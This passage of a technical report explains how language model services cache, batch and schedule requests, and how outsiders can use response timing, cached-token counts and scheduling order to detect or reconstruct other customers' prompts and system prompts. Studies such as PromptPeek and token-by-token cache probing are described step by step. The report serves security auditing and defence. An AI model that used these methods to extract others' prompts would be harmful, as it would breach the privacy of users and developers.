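# Attacks on language model services through their public interfaces: caching, batching, decoding and sampling

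## What happens to a request inside a language model service, and what can outsiders observe?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Most people use a model without having a copy of it, by sending prompts over the internet to a provider, the company that runs the model and sells access through a programming interface. Some go through a gateway, an intermediary that forwards many customers' requests to providers, often under its own account.

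Attackers can exploit the public interface without breaking into the service. They send ordinary requests or watch encrypted traffic, and draw conclusions from how long an answer takes, how large it is or what it costs. Security researchers call such by-products a side channel when they reveal information that the intended output does not.

Most of these attacks exist because customers share hardware, and they share it because the hardware is expensive. Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has over a trillion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model), which fill about 560 gigabytes. In *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models*, Chen, Flansburg and Krasnov of the network company Cloudflare say that they need at least eight H100 graphics processors to load it, before setting aside any memory for prompts. Few customers could keep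 eight such chips busy, so a provider puts many customer accounts, called tenants, on the same machines and charges each by the token. *Powering the agents*, by Chen, Flansburg and colleagues, tells Cloudflare's customers that this arrangement means contending with other people's traffic.

### Tokenising and routing

Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces a request with the prompt "The capital of France is" and a limit of 50 output tokens through vLLM, an open-source serving engine. A front-end server turns the text into a list of integers, one per token, and attaches an identifier, an arrival time and the customer's settings. At this stage, customers share little besides the server.

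A load balancer then picks one of several running copies of the model. vLLM scores each copy as four times the number of waiting requests plus the number of running ones, and sends the new request to the copy with the lowest score. A copy with two requests waiting and ten running scores 18, so vLLM would instead choose a copy with none waiting and seventeen running, which scores 17. Spreading the load this way lets the provider buy fewer machines. It also means that, even at this stage, other users' requests affect which copy handles a given request.

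Commercial providers also consider where work from earlier requests is saved, because it usually sits on one particular machine. OpenAI routes requests by current load and by a hash (a short fingerprint) of the prompt's first tokens, so prompts with the same opening tend to go to the same machine. Cloudflare lets customers label a session for the same purpose. OpenRouter's gateway, described in *prompt caching*, sends a customer's later requests back to the provider endpoint that served the earlier one.

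### The KV cache, and why prompts can share a beginning

What the machine saves are keys and values. In every layer of the model, each token gets three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The layer's output for the token at position $i$ is a weighted average of values,

$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}\propto \exp\!\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right),$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. The sum stops at $i$: a token draws on itself and on what came before it, never on what follows. In the first layer, a token's key and value come from the token itself and its position. In the second they come from the first layer's output at that position, which drew only on positions 1 to $i$. The same holds one layer up, and so on to the top. So the keys and values at position $i$ depend on tokens 1 to $i$ and on nothing later.

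Within one request, the engine can therefore store the keys and values of every token it has processed (the KV cache) and compute only those of the newest token at each step. Prompts in different requests that open with the same 3,000 tokens also have the same keys and values for those tokens, whatever comes after. Yan and Zhang (2026) point out in *Mirage* that the match has to begin at the first token. If the same contract follows two different greetings, the engine can't reuse any of the contract's keys and values.

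A prompt cache is a KV cache that the provider keeps after the request ends. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes one design. The engine splits the prompt into blocks, 16 tokens each by default. It hashes each full block's tokens together with the previous block's hash, so each hash identifies the whole prompt up to the end of that block. When a new prompt arrives, the engine looks up its hashes in order and reuses stored blocks until the first mismatch. It reuses only full blocks, so if blocks are four tokens long and a new prompt shares its first ten tokens with an earlier one, the engine reuses the cache for only eight. When memory runs short, the engine discards the least recently used blocks.

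A cache hit saves the provider from recomputing the matching text, and providers pass on part of the saving to customers. On OpenAI's recent models, storing a prefix costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price, and on most of them reading it back costs 0.1 times that price. At those rates, a long prefix shared by ten requests costs 2.15 times the price of processing it once, compared with 10 times without a cache. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists the read price for Claude Fable 5.2 as one fortieth of the input price. These discounts encourage customers to arrange their prompts for reuse. When Cloudflare persuaded its heaviest internal users to label their sessions, the share of input tokens found in the cache at peak times rose from 60% to 80%.

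A service's operator decides who can reuse whose cached blocks. OpenAI keeps a separate cache for each customer organisation. Anthropic does too, and on most platforms it also separates the workspaces within an organisation. By default, vLLM lets requests from any user share blocks. To prevent this, a request can include a salt, a secret or account-specific value that the engine mixes into the first block's hash, so that requests with different salts never match. Cache lifetimes also vary. Anthropic keeps an entry for at least five minutes after its last use, or an hour for a higher fee. OpenAI currently keeps entries for at least 30 minutes, or 12 hours at a higher rate.

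Unlike a prompt cache, a semantic cache stores finished answers, each with an embedding of its question (a list of numbers that places questions of similar meaning close together). *LaCache* (2026) explains that when a new question's embedding is similar enough to a stored one, the service returns the old answer without running the model. This saves more computation than a prompt cache but is also riskier, because the customer receives text written for somebody else. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) shows that right and wrong matches can overlap in similarity, so no threshold reliably separates them.

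### Queueing, batching, prefill and decode

After the lookup, the request joins a queue. The model then processes it in two stages that load the hardware differently. In prefill, the model processes all the uncached prompt tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. The chip's arithmetic speed usually limits this stage. In decode, the model writes the rest of the answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to fetch all the model's weights (its parameters) from memory but does little arithmetic with them.

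That fetch is the reason for batching. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) treats the simplest case, a model on one chip with short prompts. With $N$ parameters of $p$ bytes each, memory that delivers $B$ bytes a second, a chip that does $C$ operations a second and a batch of $b$ requests, one decode step takes about

$$\max\left(\frac{pN}{B},\ \frac{2Nb}{C}\right)$$

seconds, counting two operations per parameter per token. Take round numbers: 8 billion parameters of 2 bytes, 2 terabytes a second, 400 trillion operations a second. Fetching the weights takes 8 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes 0.04 milliseconds per request. A customer alone on the chip uses 8 milliseconds of it for every token, and 200 customers together use the same 8 milliseconds for 200 tokens. Past 200 the arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and each further request slows everyone. *Minions* (2025) likewise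 puts the crossover above 100 requests for most models and hardware. Schreiber, writing for the German company Aleph Alpha, adds that reading the KV cache brings a further cost, a variable one, on top of the fixed cost of the weights.

Engines use continuous batching, in which requests join and leave the batch between steps, each step being one pass through the model. This lets a new request take the place of a short one that has finished, which would otherwise stay empty until the longest answer in the batch ended. vLLM joins the tokens of all requests in a step into one long sequence and masks the attention so that each request attends only to its own tokens.

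A token budget limits how much goes into a step. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, read the code and documentation of ten schedulers in common engines and found default budgets from 768 tokens to 16,384. The usual rule serves running requests first, then admits waiting ones in order of arrival until the budget runs out. With a budget of 2,048, forty requests in decode take 40 tokens. A waiting prompt of 1,500 tokens fits whole. The next one, of 1,000, gets the remaining 508 and has to finish its other 492 in the following step. The next step starts as soon as the last one ends, so any work that drops out of the queue, for instance because a prompt was already in the cache, brings forward whatever stands behind it. (Some engines keep prefill and decode in separate steps. Cloudflare puts them on separate servers, and saw the 90th-percentile time per token fall from around 100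 milliseconds to between 20 and 30.)

### Sampling and other economies

Each pass produces a logit, or raw score, for every possible next token. The engine converts the logits into probabilities and draws one token at random, using a random number generator whose output is determined by a starting number, the seed. Customers can set a temperature, which flattens or sharpens the probabilities, and on some interfaces a logit bias, which adds a chosen number to one token's score.

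Speculative decoding reduces the number of passes through the large model. A faster method proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, using an acceptance rule that leaves the probability of every output unchanged. Cloudflare finds it most useful for predictable text, such as the fixed format a model uses to call a software tool.

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, so the model can be very large while the computation per token stays modest. Tokens from different customers in a batch may need the same expert, and in some designs they compete for space in its buffer. The content of the text affects which experts run, so it can also affect how long a step takes.

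Quantisation stores numbers, or computes with them, at lower precision. Kimi K2.5's trillion parameters take up 560 gigabytes, or about 4.5 bits each, compared with the common 16. Decoding is faster because there are fewer bytes to fetch. Some schemes choose the rounding scale from the whole batch, so the arithmetic for one customer's request depends slightly on another customer's text.

### What comes back

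The service streams tokens to the customer as the model produces them, or sends the whole answer at the end. It also sends details meant for billing and debugging.

| What the caller sees | Typical contents | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The answer, and why it stopped | Prompt, settings, random draws |
| Token probabilities, where offered | Log-probabilities of the chosen token and some rivals | The model's logits |
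| Usage fields and the bill | Counts of input, output, hidden reasoning and cached tokens | Prompt, answer, state of the cache |
| Headers and status codes | Errors, refusals for excess traffic | Load and account limits |
| Time to first token | Delay before the answer begins | Queue, uncached prompt length |
| Time between later tokens | Rhythm of the stream | Batch size, speculative decoding |

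A caller can detect a cache hit from the usage fields in a reply, without timing the response. The sample reply in Microsoft's *prompt caching* reports a prompt of 1,566 tokens, of which 1,408 came from the cache. That is 1,024 plus three of the 128-token steps in which the service counts hits. OpenAI's newest models report the exact boundary, and an OpenAI diagnostic tool gives a reason for a cache miss, though only by comparison with an earlier response from the same organisation.

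### Three attackers and one test

Another customer is the weakest attacker and the hardest to keep out. This attacker has one or more ordinary accounts, chooses the prompts it sends, stays within the rate limits and sees only the replies to its own requests. It can also send filler requests to push other customers' entries out of the cache.

A network eavesdropper sends nothing and only watches traffic between the customer and the service. Encryption hides the text of that traffic but not its size or timing. In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a gateway that decrypts requests only inside a sealed region of the processor, and listed what the surrounding machine could still observe. Their list includes the length of the request and reply, the size of each encrypted record and the timing of the stream, all of which a network eavesdropper can at least estimate.

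A dishonest provider or gateway can read the text itself. An ordinary gateway ends the customer's encrypted session and opens a new one to the provider, so it handles everything unencrypted and can alter a command on its way back to a programmer's machine. It can also serve a different model from the one it sold. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited unofficial resellers of model access and found that substitution was widespread. One reseller sold access to GPT-5 but served a model that fingerprinting identified as GLM-4-9B, which is far smaller.

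Each mechanism above can be judged by whether anything one party observes depends on what another party sent. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest case. Alice and Bob are customers of the same gateway, which forwards both their requests under a single provider account. Alice sends a long prompt. Bob then sends the same prompt, and his reply reports cached tokens, so he learns that somebody behind that account recently sent it, though not who. This can happen even if the gateway is honest. The provider's separation between organisations does not prevent it, because the provider treats Alice and Bob as one organisation.

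Sun and Xiao make the test exact by comparing two hypothetical cases. In one, the victim sends a secret text; in the other, the victim sends an equally long text that nobody else has. Everything else is the same. The service passes only if everything the attacker can observe from then on follows the same probability distribution in both cases. This covers all the attacker's requests and bills, not just the request that probes for the secret. An eavesdropper observes packet sizes and times. A dishonest provider already has the text, so the test must be reversed to check whether the customer can observe anything that depends on which model the provider ran.

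Few systems pass outright, so researchers measure by how much they fail. The attacker's advantage is

$$\Pr[\text{says ``cached''}\mid\text{cached}]-\Pr[\text{says ``cached''}\mid\text{not cached}].$$

An attacker might answer "cached" whenever the first token arrives within 200 milliseconds. If this happens in 90 of 100 trials when the text is in the cache and in 15 of 100 when it isn't, the attacker's advantage is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. Tossing a coin or always answering "cached" gives an advantage of 0, and always answering correctly gives an advantage of 1.

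Most of an attacker's "cached" answers can be wrong even when its advantage is high. Suppose the same attacker tests 10,000 candidate texts, of which 100 are in the cache. It flags 90 of those, but also 1,485 of the 9,900 that are not cached, so only about 6% of the texts it flags are in the cache. The attacker can't confirm a result by repeating the probe, because the first probe may have put the text in the cache.

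## Can response times show that someone else has sent the same text?

When customers share a prompt cache, any of them can test whether someone else has recently sent a particular text. The attacker sends the text and measures how long the first token of the reply takes to arrive. A short wait suggests that the text was already in the cache, and if the attacker has never sent it before, another customer probably has. Researchers call this membership inference.

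The test gives only a yes or no, and the attacker must already have the text, but the result can still be useful. Sun and colleagues point out in *KeyPooling* that a rival holding a company's confidential instructions could confirm that somebody is using them in a live product, and that a person offered a supposedly leaked prompt could check whether it is genuine. Tests on published text can reveal information too. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, compare this to browser caches, which hold public pages but still reveal who has been reading them. A hit on a coding agent's published instructions means that somebody used that agent within the cache's lifetime, and repeated tests give an idea of how widely people use it. If only a few customers share the cache, the attacker may be able to guess which one used the agent.

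### The 2024 audit

In 2024, some providers said they cached prompts but didn't say who shared the cache, and others may have been caching without announcing it. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) showed how to test from outside whether a provider cached prompts and who shared the cache, using two of their own accounts, one as the victim and one as the attacker.

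The victim account sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters separated by spaces. The attacker account then sends a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters and a new random ending, and asks for only one token of output, so that the total response time is the time to first token. The attacker's prompt should be a cache hit if the two accounts share a cache. For comparison, Gu and colleagues also timed prompts of 5,000 new random letters, which had to be misses, and collected 250 timings of each kind.

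Using random letters makes it very unlikely that a prompt meant to miss the cache will match a stranger's prompt. With ordinary English, some supposed misses might be hits, because nobody can be sure that a sentence is new to a busy service. Two strings of random upper- and lower-case letters agree on their first 15 letters with a probability below $10^{-25}$. The letters also keep every prompt the same length in tokens, because common tokenisers split text at spaces and turn each letter into one token. Each trial uses a new string, so the attacker's earlier probes can't cause later hits.

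Gu and colleagues also sent the two kinds of request in random order, because network and server speeds vary over the day. If they had sent all the supposed hits at night and all the misses at noon, the hits would have looked faster even without a cache.

To compare the two groups they used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Let $F_{\text{hit}}(t)$ be the share of supposed hits that came back within $t$ seconds, and $F_{\text{miss}}(t)$ the same share for the misses. The test finds the largest gap,

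$$D=\max_t\,\bigl[F_{\text{hit}}(t)-F_{\text{miss}}(t)\bigr],$$

and gives the probability, or p-value, of a gap at least that large if caching made no difference. Gu and colleagues reported caching only when the p-value was below $10^{-8}$, and tightened the threshold when they ran several tests on one service. With 250 timings in each group, the p-value drops below $10^{-8}$ once $D$ reaches 0.272.

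$D$ also measures how well an attacker could do. An attacker who answers "cached" whenever a reply arrives within $t$ seconds has an advantage of $F_{\text{hit}}(t)-F_{\text{miss}}(t)$, and $D$ is that advantage at the best cut-off, at least on the sample measured.

Such a strict threshold makes false positives very unlikely, but the audit will miss weak signals. DeepSeek's replies, for example, stated how many tokens had come from the cache, so Gu and colleagues knew they were getting hits, but the audit could not distinguish the timings of hits and misses (p = 0.75).

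### What it found

Gu and colleagues ran the tests in September and early October 2024. Each test of a chat model cost at most $8.44. They tested first with a single account, then with two users in the same organisation, and finally with two unrelated customers. They stopped testing a service once they found no caching. They found caching at 8 of 17 providers, and at 7 of those 8, unrelated customers shared a cache.

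| Provider and model | Times the victim had to send the prompt | p-value, unrelated customers | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicate, Llama 3 8B | 1 | 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁵⁰ | 1.00 |
| Perplexity, Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁷⁴ | 0.77 |
| Deep Infra, Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 7.5 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.57 |
| Azure, text-embedding-3-small | 25 | 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.43 |
| OpenAI, text-embedding-3-small | 25 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.41 |
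| Fireworks, Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 9.0 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.38 |
| Lepton, Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.30 |

(The values of $D$ follow from the p-values and the sample size. The timings are the customer's own, except at Replicate, where they come from the server's reply.)

At Replicate, every supposed hit came back faster than every miss. At Lepton, the evidence of sharing was very strong, but an attacker with one probe would have had an advantage of only 0.30. The p-value measures the strength of the evidence about the provider's policy after 500 timings, while an attacker who wants to know about one particular text gets only one try.

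Some of the shortfall probably comes from routing. If a service sends each request to a random server and each server has its own cache, a probe may reach one that never received the victim's text. That would explain why the victim had to send its prompt 25 times before tests of the OpenAI and Azure embedding services gave a clear result.

The eighth provider, Anthropic, shared Claude 3 Haiku's cache within an organisation but not between organisations. OpenAI did the same for its chat model GPT-4o mini. Both companies' documentation described this policy, which provides a useful check on the method. For Claude 3 Haiku, the p-value was about $10^{-31}$ within one organisation and between 0.24 and 0.87 across two.

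Gu and colleagues told the providers about their findings in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations, and OpenAI fixed its embedding service. The table therefore records results from 2024 and shouldn't be used to judge these companies' current services.

It also describes conditions that suited the attacker, with long prompts that the victim had sent moments earlier. When Gu and colleagues shortened the prompts on three of the services, accuracy held up until the prompts were about 1,000 tokens long, and below that it fell towards chance. They tested only one or two models at each provider, usually the cheapest chat model. They also tried to recover an unknown prompt token by token, but couldn't do it reliably.

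The providers' changes concerned who shares a cache. Response times still depend on how much of a prompt the model has to process, as Sun and Xiao's tests on current services from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show. They sent either a very long prompt of fresh text or one of 64 tokens, and tried to tell which it was from the time to first token. The estimated advantage was 0.997 at Anthropic, 0.793 at OpenAI and 0.992 at Google. Other requests sent just afterwards showed no trace of the difference. A hit skips much of the work of reading a long prompt, so a customer could probably still detect a large hit on someone else's text if the cache allowed one. Hits on prompts of a few thousand tokens save far less time and would be harder to see. (In *Isonomy* the long prompts ran to 98,000 tokens or more in the runs for which Sun and Xiao give an overall minimum advantage, 0.76.)

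### What a cache hit revealed about a hidden model

Gu and colleagues learned about the architecture of OpenAI's embedding model as well as its cache. An embedding model can be an encoder, in which the processing of each token depends on the whole text, or a decoder-only model, in which it depends only on that token and earlier ones. Virtually every chat model is decoder-only, so a cache can reuse the beginning of a prompt even when the rest changes.

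Changing the last word of a text changes an encoder's keys and values for the earlier words from the second layer up, so the stored ones can't be reused. Gu and colleagues changed the last 5% of each prompt they sent to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and still got cache hits. The embedding changed too, which ruled out OpenAI returning a stored answer for similar text. So if the model is a transformer, the standard design for language models, it must be decoder-only, which OpenAI had not published.

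Giving each customer a separate cache doesn't prevent this inference, because the attacker only needs hits on its own prompts. A company that wants to keep its architecture secret would have to turn off caching or slow down cache hits.

The embeddings also showed signs of caching, so a customer could have recognised many of the hits without measuring response times. In one series, Gu and colleagues sent the same prompt 25 times. Six replies took 32 to 39 milliseconds and contained identical embeddings. The other 19 took at least 76 milliseconds, and their embeddings differed slightly from those in the fast replies. Across the service, these differences were around $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-5}$ in each coordinate. Gu and colleagues suspect that OpenAI stored the cached keys and values at lower precision.

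### Gateways put strangers behind one account

By late 2025 providers typically shared a cache only within an account or organisation. Customers of a gateway that forwards all their requests under one account could still share a cache.

In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested this on OpenRouter between November 12 and December 8, 2025. He compared three ways of reaching OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks: calling the provider directly, going through OpenRouter with OpenRouter's provider accounts, and going through OpenRouter with the customer's own provider keys. He used the same kind of random-letter prompt as Gu and colleagues, with 3,891 of its 4,096 tokens shared, and again required a p-value below $10^{-8}$. Each round included a request certain to miss the cache, a victim's request to fill it and an attacker's probe, so network slowdowns affected hits and misses alike. He ran 250 rounds for each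 combination of provider and route.

Fahey also read the cached-token count in each reply. The results for two different accounts were these:

| Provider | Called directly | Through OpenRouter's accounts | Through OpenRouter, own keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | p = 0.61 | p = 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | p = 0.61 |
| Groq | p = 0.008, no cached tokens | p = 0.002, cached tokens in 100% of probes | p = 0.69, no cached tokens |
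| OpenAI | p = 0.69, no cached tokens | p = 0.61, cached tokens in 4.8% of probes | p = 0.16, no cached tokens |

All three providers kept separate caches for direct customers, including Fireworks, where strangers had shared a cache a year earlier. All three showed some cache sharing between customers who used OpenRouter's accounts, but none when customers used their own keys through OpenRouter. The sharing therefore came from the pooled accounts, not from routing requests through OpenRouter.

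The OpenAI figure amounts to about 12 probes in 250, far below the 50% that Fahey had set as the threshold for a positive result. He counts it as positive anyway, because random prompts of this length can't match a stranger's by accident. This seems to be good evidence that the path exists, but an attacker who relied on it in those weeks would have missed about 19 cached texts in 20.

In two of Fahey's tests that called Groq directly, average response times would have misled an attacker. In the first, one account hit its own cache, and the hits took 0.766 seconds on average while the misses took 0.460. Fahey does not explain this, but perhaps the hits had to wait for the machine that held the cache while the misses went to idle ones. A test that looks only for faster replies, like the one Gu and colleagues used, would have found no caching. In the second test, which used two accounts, no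 reply reported cached tokens, yet the supposed hits were 0.14 seconds faster on average than the misses.

Fahey tested one model per provider, so his results don't show how OpenRouter's other models behaved. He reported the problem to OpenRouter in November 2025. The company acknowledged the report and asked to see his code, but after he gave it access he heard nothing more.

### Reading the token count instead of the clock

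In the Groq test, the cached-token count answered a question that timing could not. OpenRouter's *prompt caching* explains that OpenRouter passes this count on with every reply, along with the amount saved.

Sun and colleagues built their method in *KeyPooling* around this number. They played both Alice and Bob, the two customers of one gateway, and added two control requests to the exchange:

1. Alice sends a new random prompt.
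2. Bob sends the same prompt.
3. Alice sends it again.
4. Bob sends an unrelated prompt.

If Bob can read Alice's cache, the cached-token counts for the four requests are 0, 1408, 1408, 0. If he can't, they are 0, 0, 1408, 0. The third request, Alice's second, checks that the prompt is still cached. Without it, a zero for Bob could also mean that the provider never stored the prompt or that the entry had expired. The fourth request, Bob's unrelated prompt, checks that the service doesn't report cached tokens for everything, which could make it look as if Bob can read Alice's cache when he can't.

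Timing added almost no information. Sun and colleagues also had 380 response times from non-streamed replies, 151 of them hits. When they used speed to rank hits ahead of misses, they got 51.8% of pairs right, where guessing gives 50%. Those timings came from older records and did not isolate the first token, so they don't prove that timing would fail in a careful test. But an attacker who can see the cached-token count has no reason to use timing. Removing that field wouldn't hide the count, because cached tokens cost less and an attacker could work out the count from the price.

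### How common pooling is

Sun and colleagues examined five open-source gateways, including the widely used LiteLLM. By default, none considers the customer's identity when choosing a provider key. When two customers shared a key, all five gateways let one customer read the other's cache, at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Buying more keys doesn't fix the problem by itself. Three of the five gateways choose a key separately for each request, so extra keys spread each customer's prompts over more shared caches.

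Sun and colleagues looked at the 28 closed chat models that appeared in OpenRouter's daily top 50 by traffic in the week to August 1, 2026. They found caches shared between customers on 12 models and no sharing on 1. Tests on another 11 were inconclusive, and they didn't test the remaining 4. The 12 models accounted for 33.7% of the traffic to closed models in the sample and 7.1% of all OpenRouter traffic. These percentages measure how popular the affected models were, not how many requests were open to probing. A model counted as affected if a single route had shared a cache, and all the tests used the same pair of accounts, which might have been assigned a different provider key on another day. On one route, they repeated Fahey's comparison and got the same result. Bob read Alice's cache in five trials out of five through OpenRouter's accounts and in none of five with separate keys.

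Results for smaller commercial gateways were mixed. Of four services that Sun and colleagues could match to one of the open-source gateways, three showed sharing, but one of these showed it in only 2 of 9 valid trials and another in only 1 of 8. Two more services of unknown design showed sharing in both directions. The researchers tested whichever services they could get two accounts on, so these numbers don't show how common sharing is across the market.

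The argument that pooling must be common relies more on the small number of separate caches that providers offer than on these samples. A customer has to ask OpenAI for a second organisation, and Anthropic allows at most 100 workspaces in each organisation. A gateway with 10,000 customers and one Anthropic organisation therefore has to put about 100 customers in each workspace. OpenRouter reports 10 million users and more than 200 trillion tokens a month. Some gateways resell consumer subscriptions, which have no workspaces at all.

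Whether a shared cache leaks anything depends on the provider. Anthropic caches a prompt only if the customer turns caching on in the request, so an attacker can't detect other prompts through the cache. Sun and colleagues found no sharing between customers in valid tests of Google's automatic Gemini cache.

Real prompts can meet the same conditions as the artificial test with random letters. A cache usually requires a match of at least several hundred tokens, and the minimum is 1,024 on OpenAI's recent models. Sun and colleagues collected 17 published sets of instructions that the coding agents Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode send ahead of the user's request. Each contained between 1,559 and 8,794 tokens that were the same on every run. An attacker can copy that opening, which is long enough to meet the minimum by itself, and add a guess about what follows.

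OpenAI now warns business customers about "cache-hit probing" in its documentation and advises them to attach a separate cache key to each user's requests. The gateway has to set the key itself and make sure it reaches OpenAI. In *KeyPooling*, a gateway customer who could choose the key was able to probe the cache again by copying another customer's key, and LiteLLM's chat interface dropped the key.

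Customers can also use their own provider keys, which restored separation in tests by Fahey and by Sun and colleagues. But this protection can lapse without the customer noticing. According to OpenRouter's *BYOK*, if a customer's keys fail or reach their rate limit, OpenRouter by default sends the request through its shared accounts. To prevent this, the customer must turn on the "Always use for this provider" setting and accept that some requests will fail.

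## Can an attacker reconstruct another customer's prompt from a shared cache?

An attacker who can test whether a text is cached can search for an unknown prompt word by word, adding each new guess to the last one that hit the cache. Suppose the attacker knows that a cached prompt begins "Imagine you are". The attacker sends those words followed by "a", then by "the", then by "an". If only the probe with "an" hits the cache, the next word of the prompt is "an", and the attacker starts guessing the word after it.

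The search takes few probes because each hit confirms one token by itself. If the attacker tries ten guesses for every token and the right one is always among them, a five-token phrase takes at most 50 probes, compared with up to 100,000 if the attacker could test only complete phrases. The guesses can come from an ordinary language model on the attacker's own computer, since such models predict the next token. The model should split text into tokens the same way as the target, which is easy to arrange because providers commonly publish their tokenisers.

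One more matching token changes the response time very little, however, so the attacker needs some way to notice it.

### Reading the order of replies

*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, NDSS security symposium, February 2025) describes PromptPeek, an attack that does not need precise timing. PromptPeek exploits a scheduling rule in SGLang, an open-source serving engine that matches cached text token by token. When several requests are waiting, SGLang first serves the one with the longest match in the cache.

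The attacker sends a group of identical dummy requests ending in a very unlikely token, such as "Imagine you are %", then its guesses at the victim's prompt, then more copies of the dummy. The first dummies put "Imagine you are %" in the cache and fill the running batch, so the remaining requests have to queue. Each queued dummy matches four cached tokens. The right guess also matches four, because the victim's prompt is in the cache, but a wrong guess matches only three. SGLang serves requests with longer matches first, so it serves the right guess among the dummies and the wrong ones last. If every guess comes back after the last dummy, none was right.

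In one example, the attacker knew a template that asks the model to calculate a person's body mass index. PromptPeek recovered the victim's entries ("male", "35", "90kg" and "5 feet 9 inches") with 60 requests, not counting dummy requests. Wu and colleagues sent guesses one at a time in the tests that counted requests, and their server ran up to 16 requests at once. By their rule, each guess then needs at least 17 dummies before it and 17 after, which would bring the total to about 2,100 requests. Sending guesses in larger groups would reduce the total.

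They ran these tests on one A100 graphics processor with the model Llama 2 13B, and the victim was the only other user.

| Type of prompt | Whole prompt recovered, nothing known | Guesses per token | Private entries recovered, template known | Guesses per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace templates with blanks | 56 of 180 | 212 | 170 of 180 | 132 |
| Role descriptions ("act as my shopper") | 120 of 153 | 126 | 151 of 153 | 68 |
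| Single instructions | 899 of 1,000 | 172 | 997 of 1,000 | 50 |

The paper's headline 95% success rate for whole prompts includes prompts that the attack recovered only in part. The attack fully recovered fewer than a third of the marketplace templates, which contain emojis, typing errors and odd layouts.

The number of guesses per token varied widely around these averages. When the attacker knew either the template or the user's entries, over 90% of tokens took fewer than ten guesses. A few rare tokens accounted for most of the guesses. The token "Frank", in a question about the Frankish Kingdom, took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it. After 1,200 guesses, PromptPeek still hadn't found the first token of a sentence in Turkish. A single missed token stops the search, because the attacker can't test the tokens after it.

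### Timing a single token

*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) measured response time instead, which works whatever order the scheduler uses. It estimated how much time one cached token saves. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 billion operations to process a token, and an A100 GPU can do at most 312 trillion a second, so processing an uncached token takes about 0.045 milliseconds. Fetching a cached token's stored keys and values takes less than a hundredth of that. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the saving is about 0.45 milliseconds.

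On a local server running such a model under SGLang, one timing identified 88% of hits and wrongly flagged 10% of misses. Song and colleagues then timed each guess ten times, alongside a control prompt that was certain to miss. This raised the share of hits identified to 99% and cut false alarms to 0.3%. (vLLM had a similar leak. OSV (2025), a public database of software flaws, records that an eight-token match separated hits from misses almost perfectly, but rates the flaw's severity as low.)

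If an attacker times the same guess ten times, the first probe puts the guess in the cache, and the next nine would hit regardless of what the victim had sent. Song and colleagues therefore cleared the cache with 15 unrelated requests of about 200 tokens each, which took around five seconds. Clearing the cache also removes the victim's text. Their target was a chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer puts in front of every conversation, so the attacker could return it to the cache by using the chatbot again. This would not work for a message that somebody sends only once.

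The attack recovered tokens with a reported accuracy of 89.0%, using 5.57 guesses and 111.46 queries for each recovered token. This count seems to exclude the requests that clear the cache, because ten timings of each guess and ten of its control make 20 queries, and 5.57 times 20 is about 111. If the cache must be cleared before every timing of a guess, the attacker must also send more than 800 filler requests per token and wait between four and five minutes.

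Song and colleagues attacked 200 prompts, giving up on a token after 80 attempts, and recovered few of the prompts in full. In the 100 prompts where the attack did best, it recovered 11.58 tokens on average, about the length of a short sentence. The longest recovery was 81 tokens of a travel planner's instructions, which took 10,260 queries. The researchers mainly blamed the incomplete recoveries on the guessing model, which they had trained for only a few hours.

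### Training a better guesser

In *OPTILEAK*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) assumed that the attacker knows the victim's field, as a dishonest hospital employee would, and can train a small model on public text from it. They first fine-tuned the model on questions and answers from the field. They then identified "hard tokens", which the fine-tuned model ranked far down its list of predictions. In "Patient presents skin rash", for example, it ranked "skin" 478th. In a second round of training, they trained the model to rank each hard token above the wrong one it had confidently predicted.

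They tested the guesser with PromptPeek's method on a local SGLang server. These are the results for a guesser with 3 billion parameters:

| Test questions | Requests per token, untrained | After fine-tuning | After both rounds | Success within 1,000 requests, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceBench (finance) | 240.81 | 20.81 | 19.29 | 2% → 90% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 41.99 | 26.37 | 21.60 | 37.3% → 55.3% |
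| PubMedQA (medicine) | 628.50 | 220.85 | 208.72 | 3% → 31% |

The often-quoted 12.48-fold reduction in requests per token was measured on FinanceBench. On the medical questions, the reductions were about twofold and threefold. Most of the gain came from ordinary fine-tuning, and it was largest in finance, where the questions follow more regular patterns. A guesser trained on the wrong field did worse than an untrained one. After training on finance, it needed 966.59 requests per token on PubMedQA. The attacker therefore needs to know roughly what the victim is writing about, but doesn't need expensive equipment, because larger guessers were no better overall.

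### What matching in blocks costs the attacker

These searches relied on a cache that matches prompts one token at a time. By default, vLLM matches blocks of 16 tokens, so a guess produces no hit until all 16 are right.

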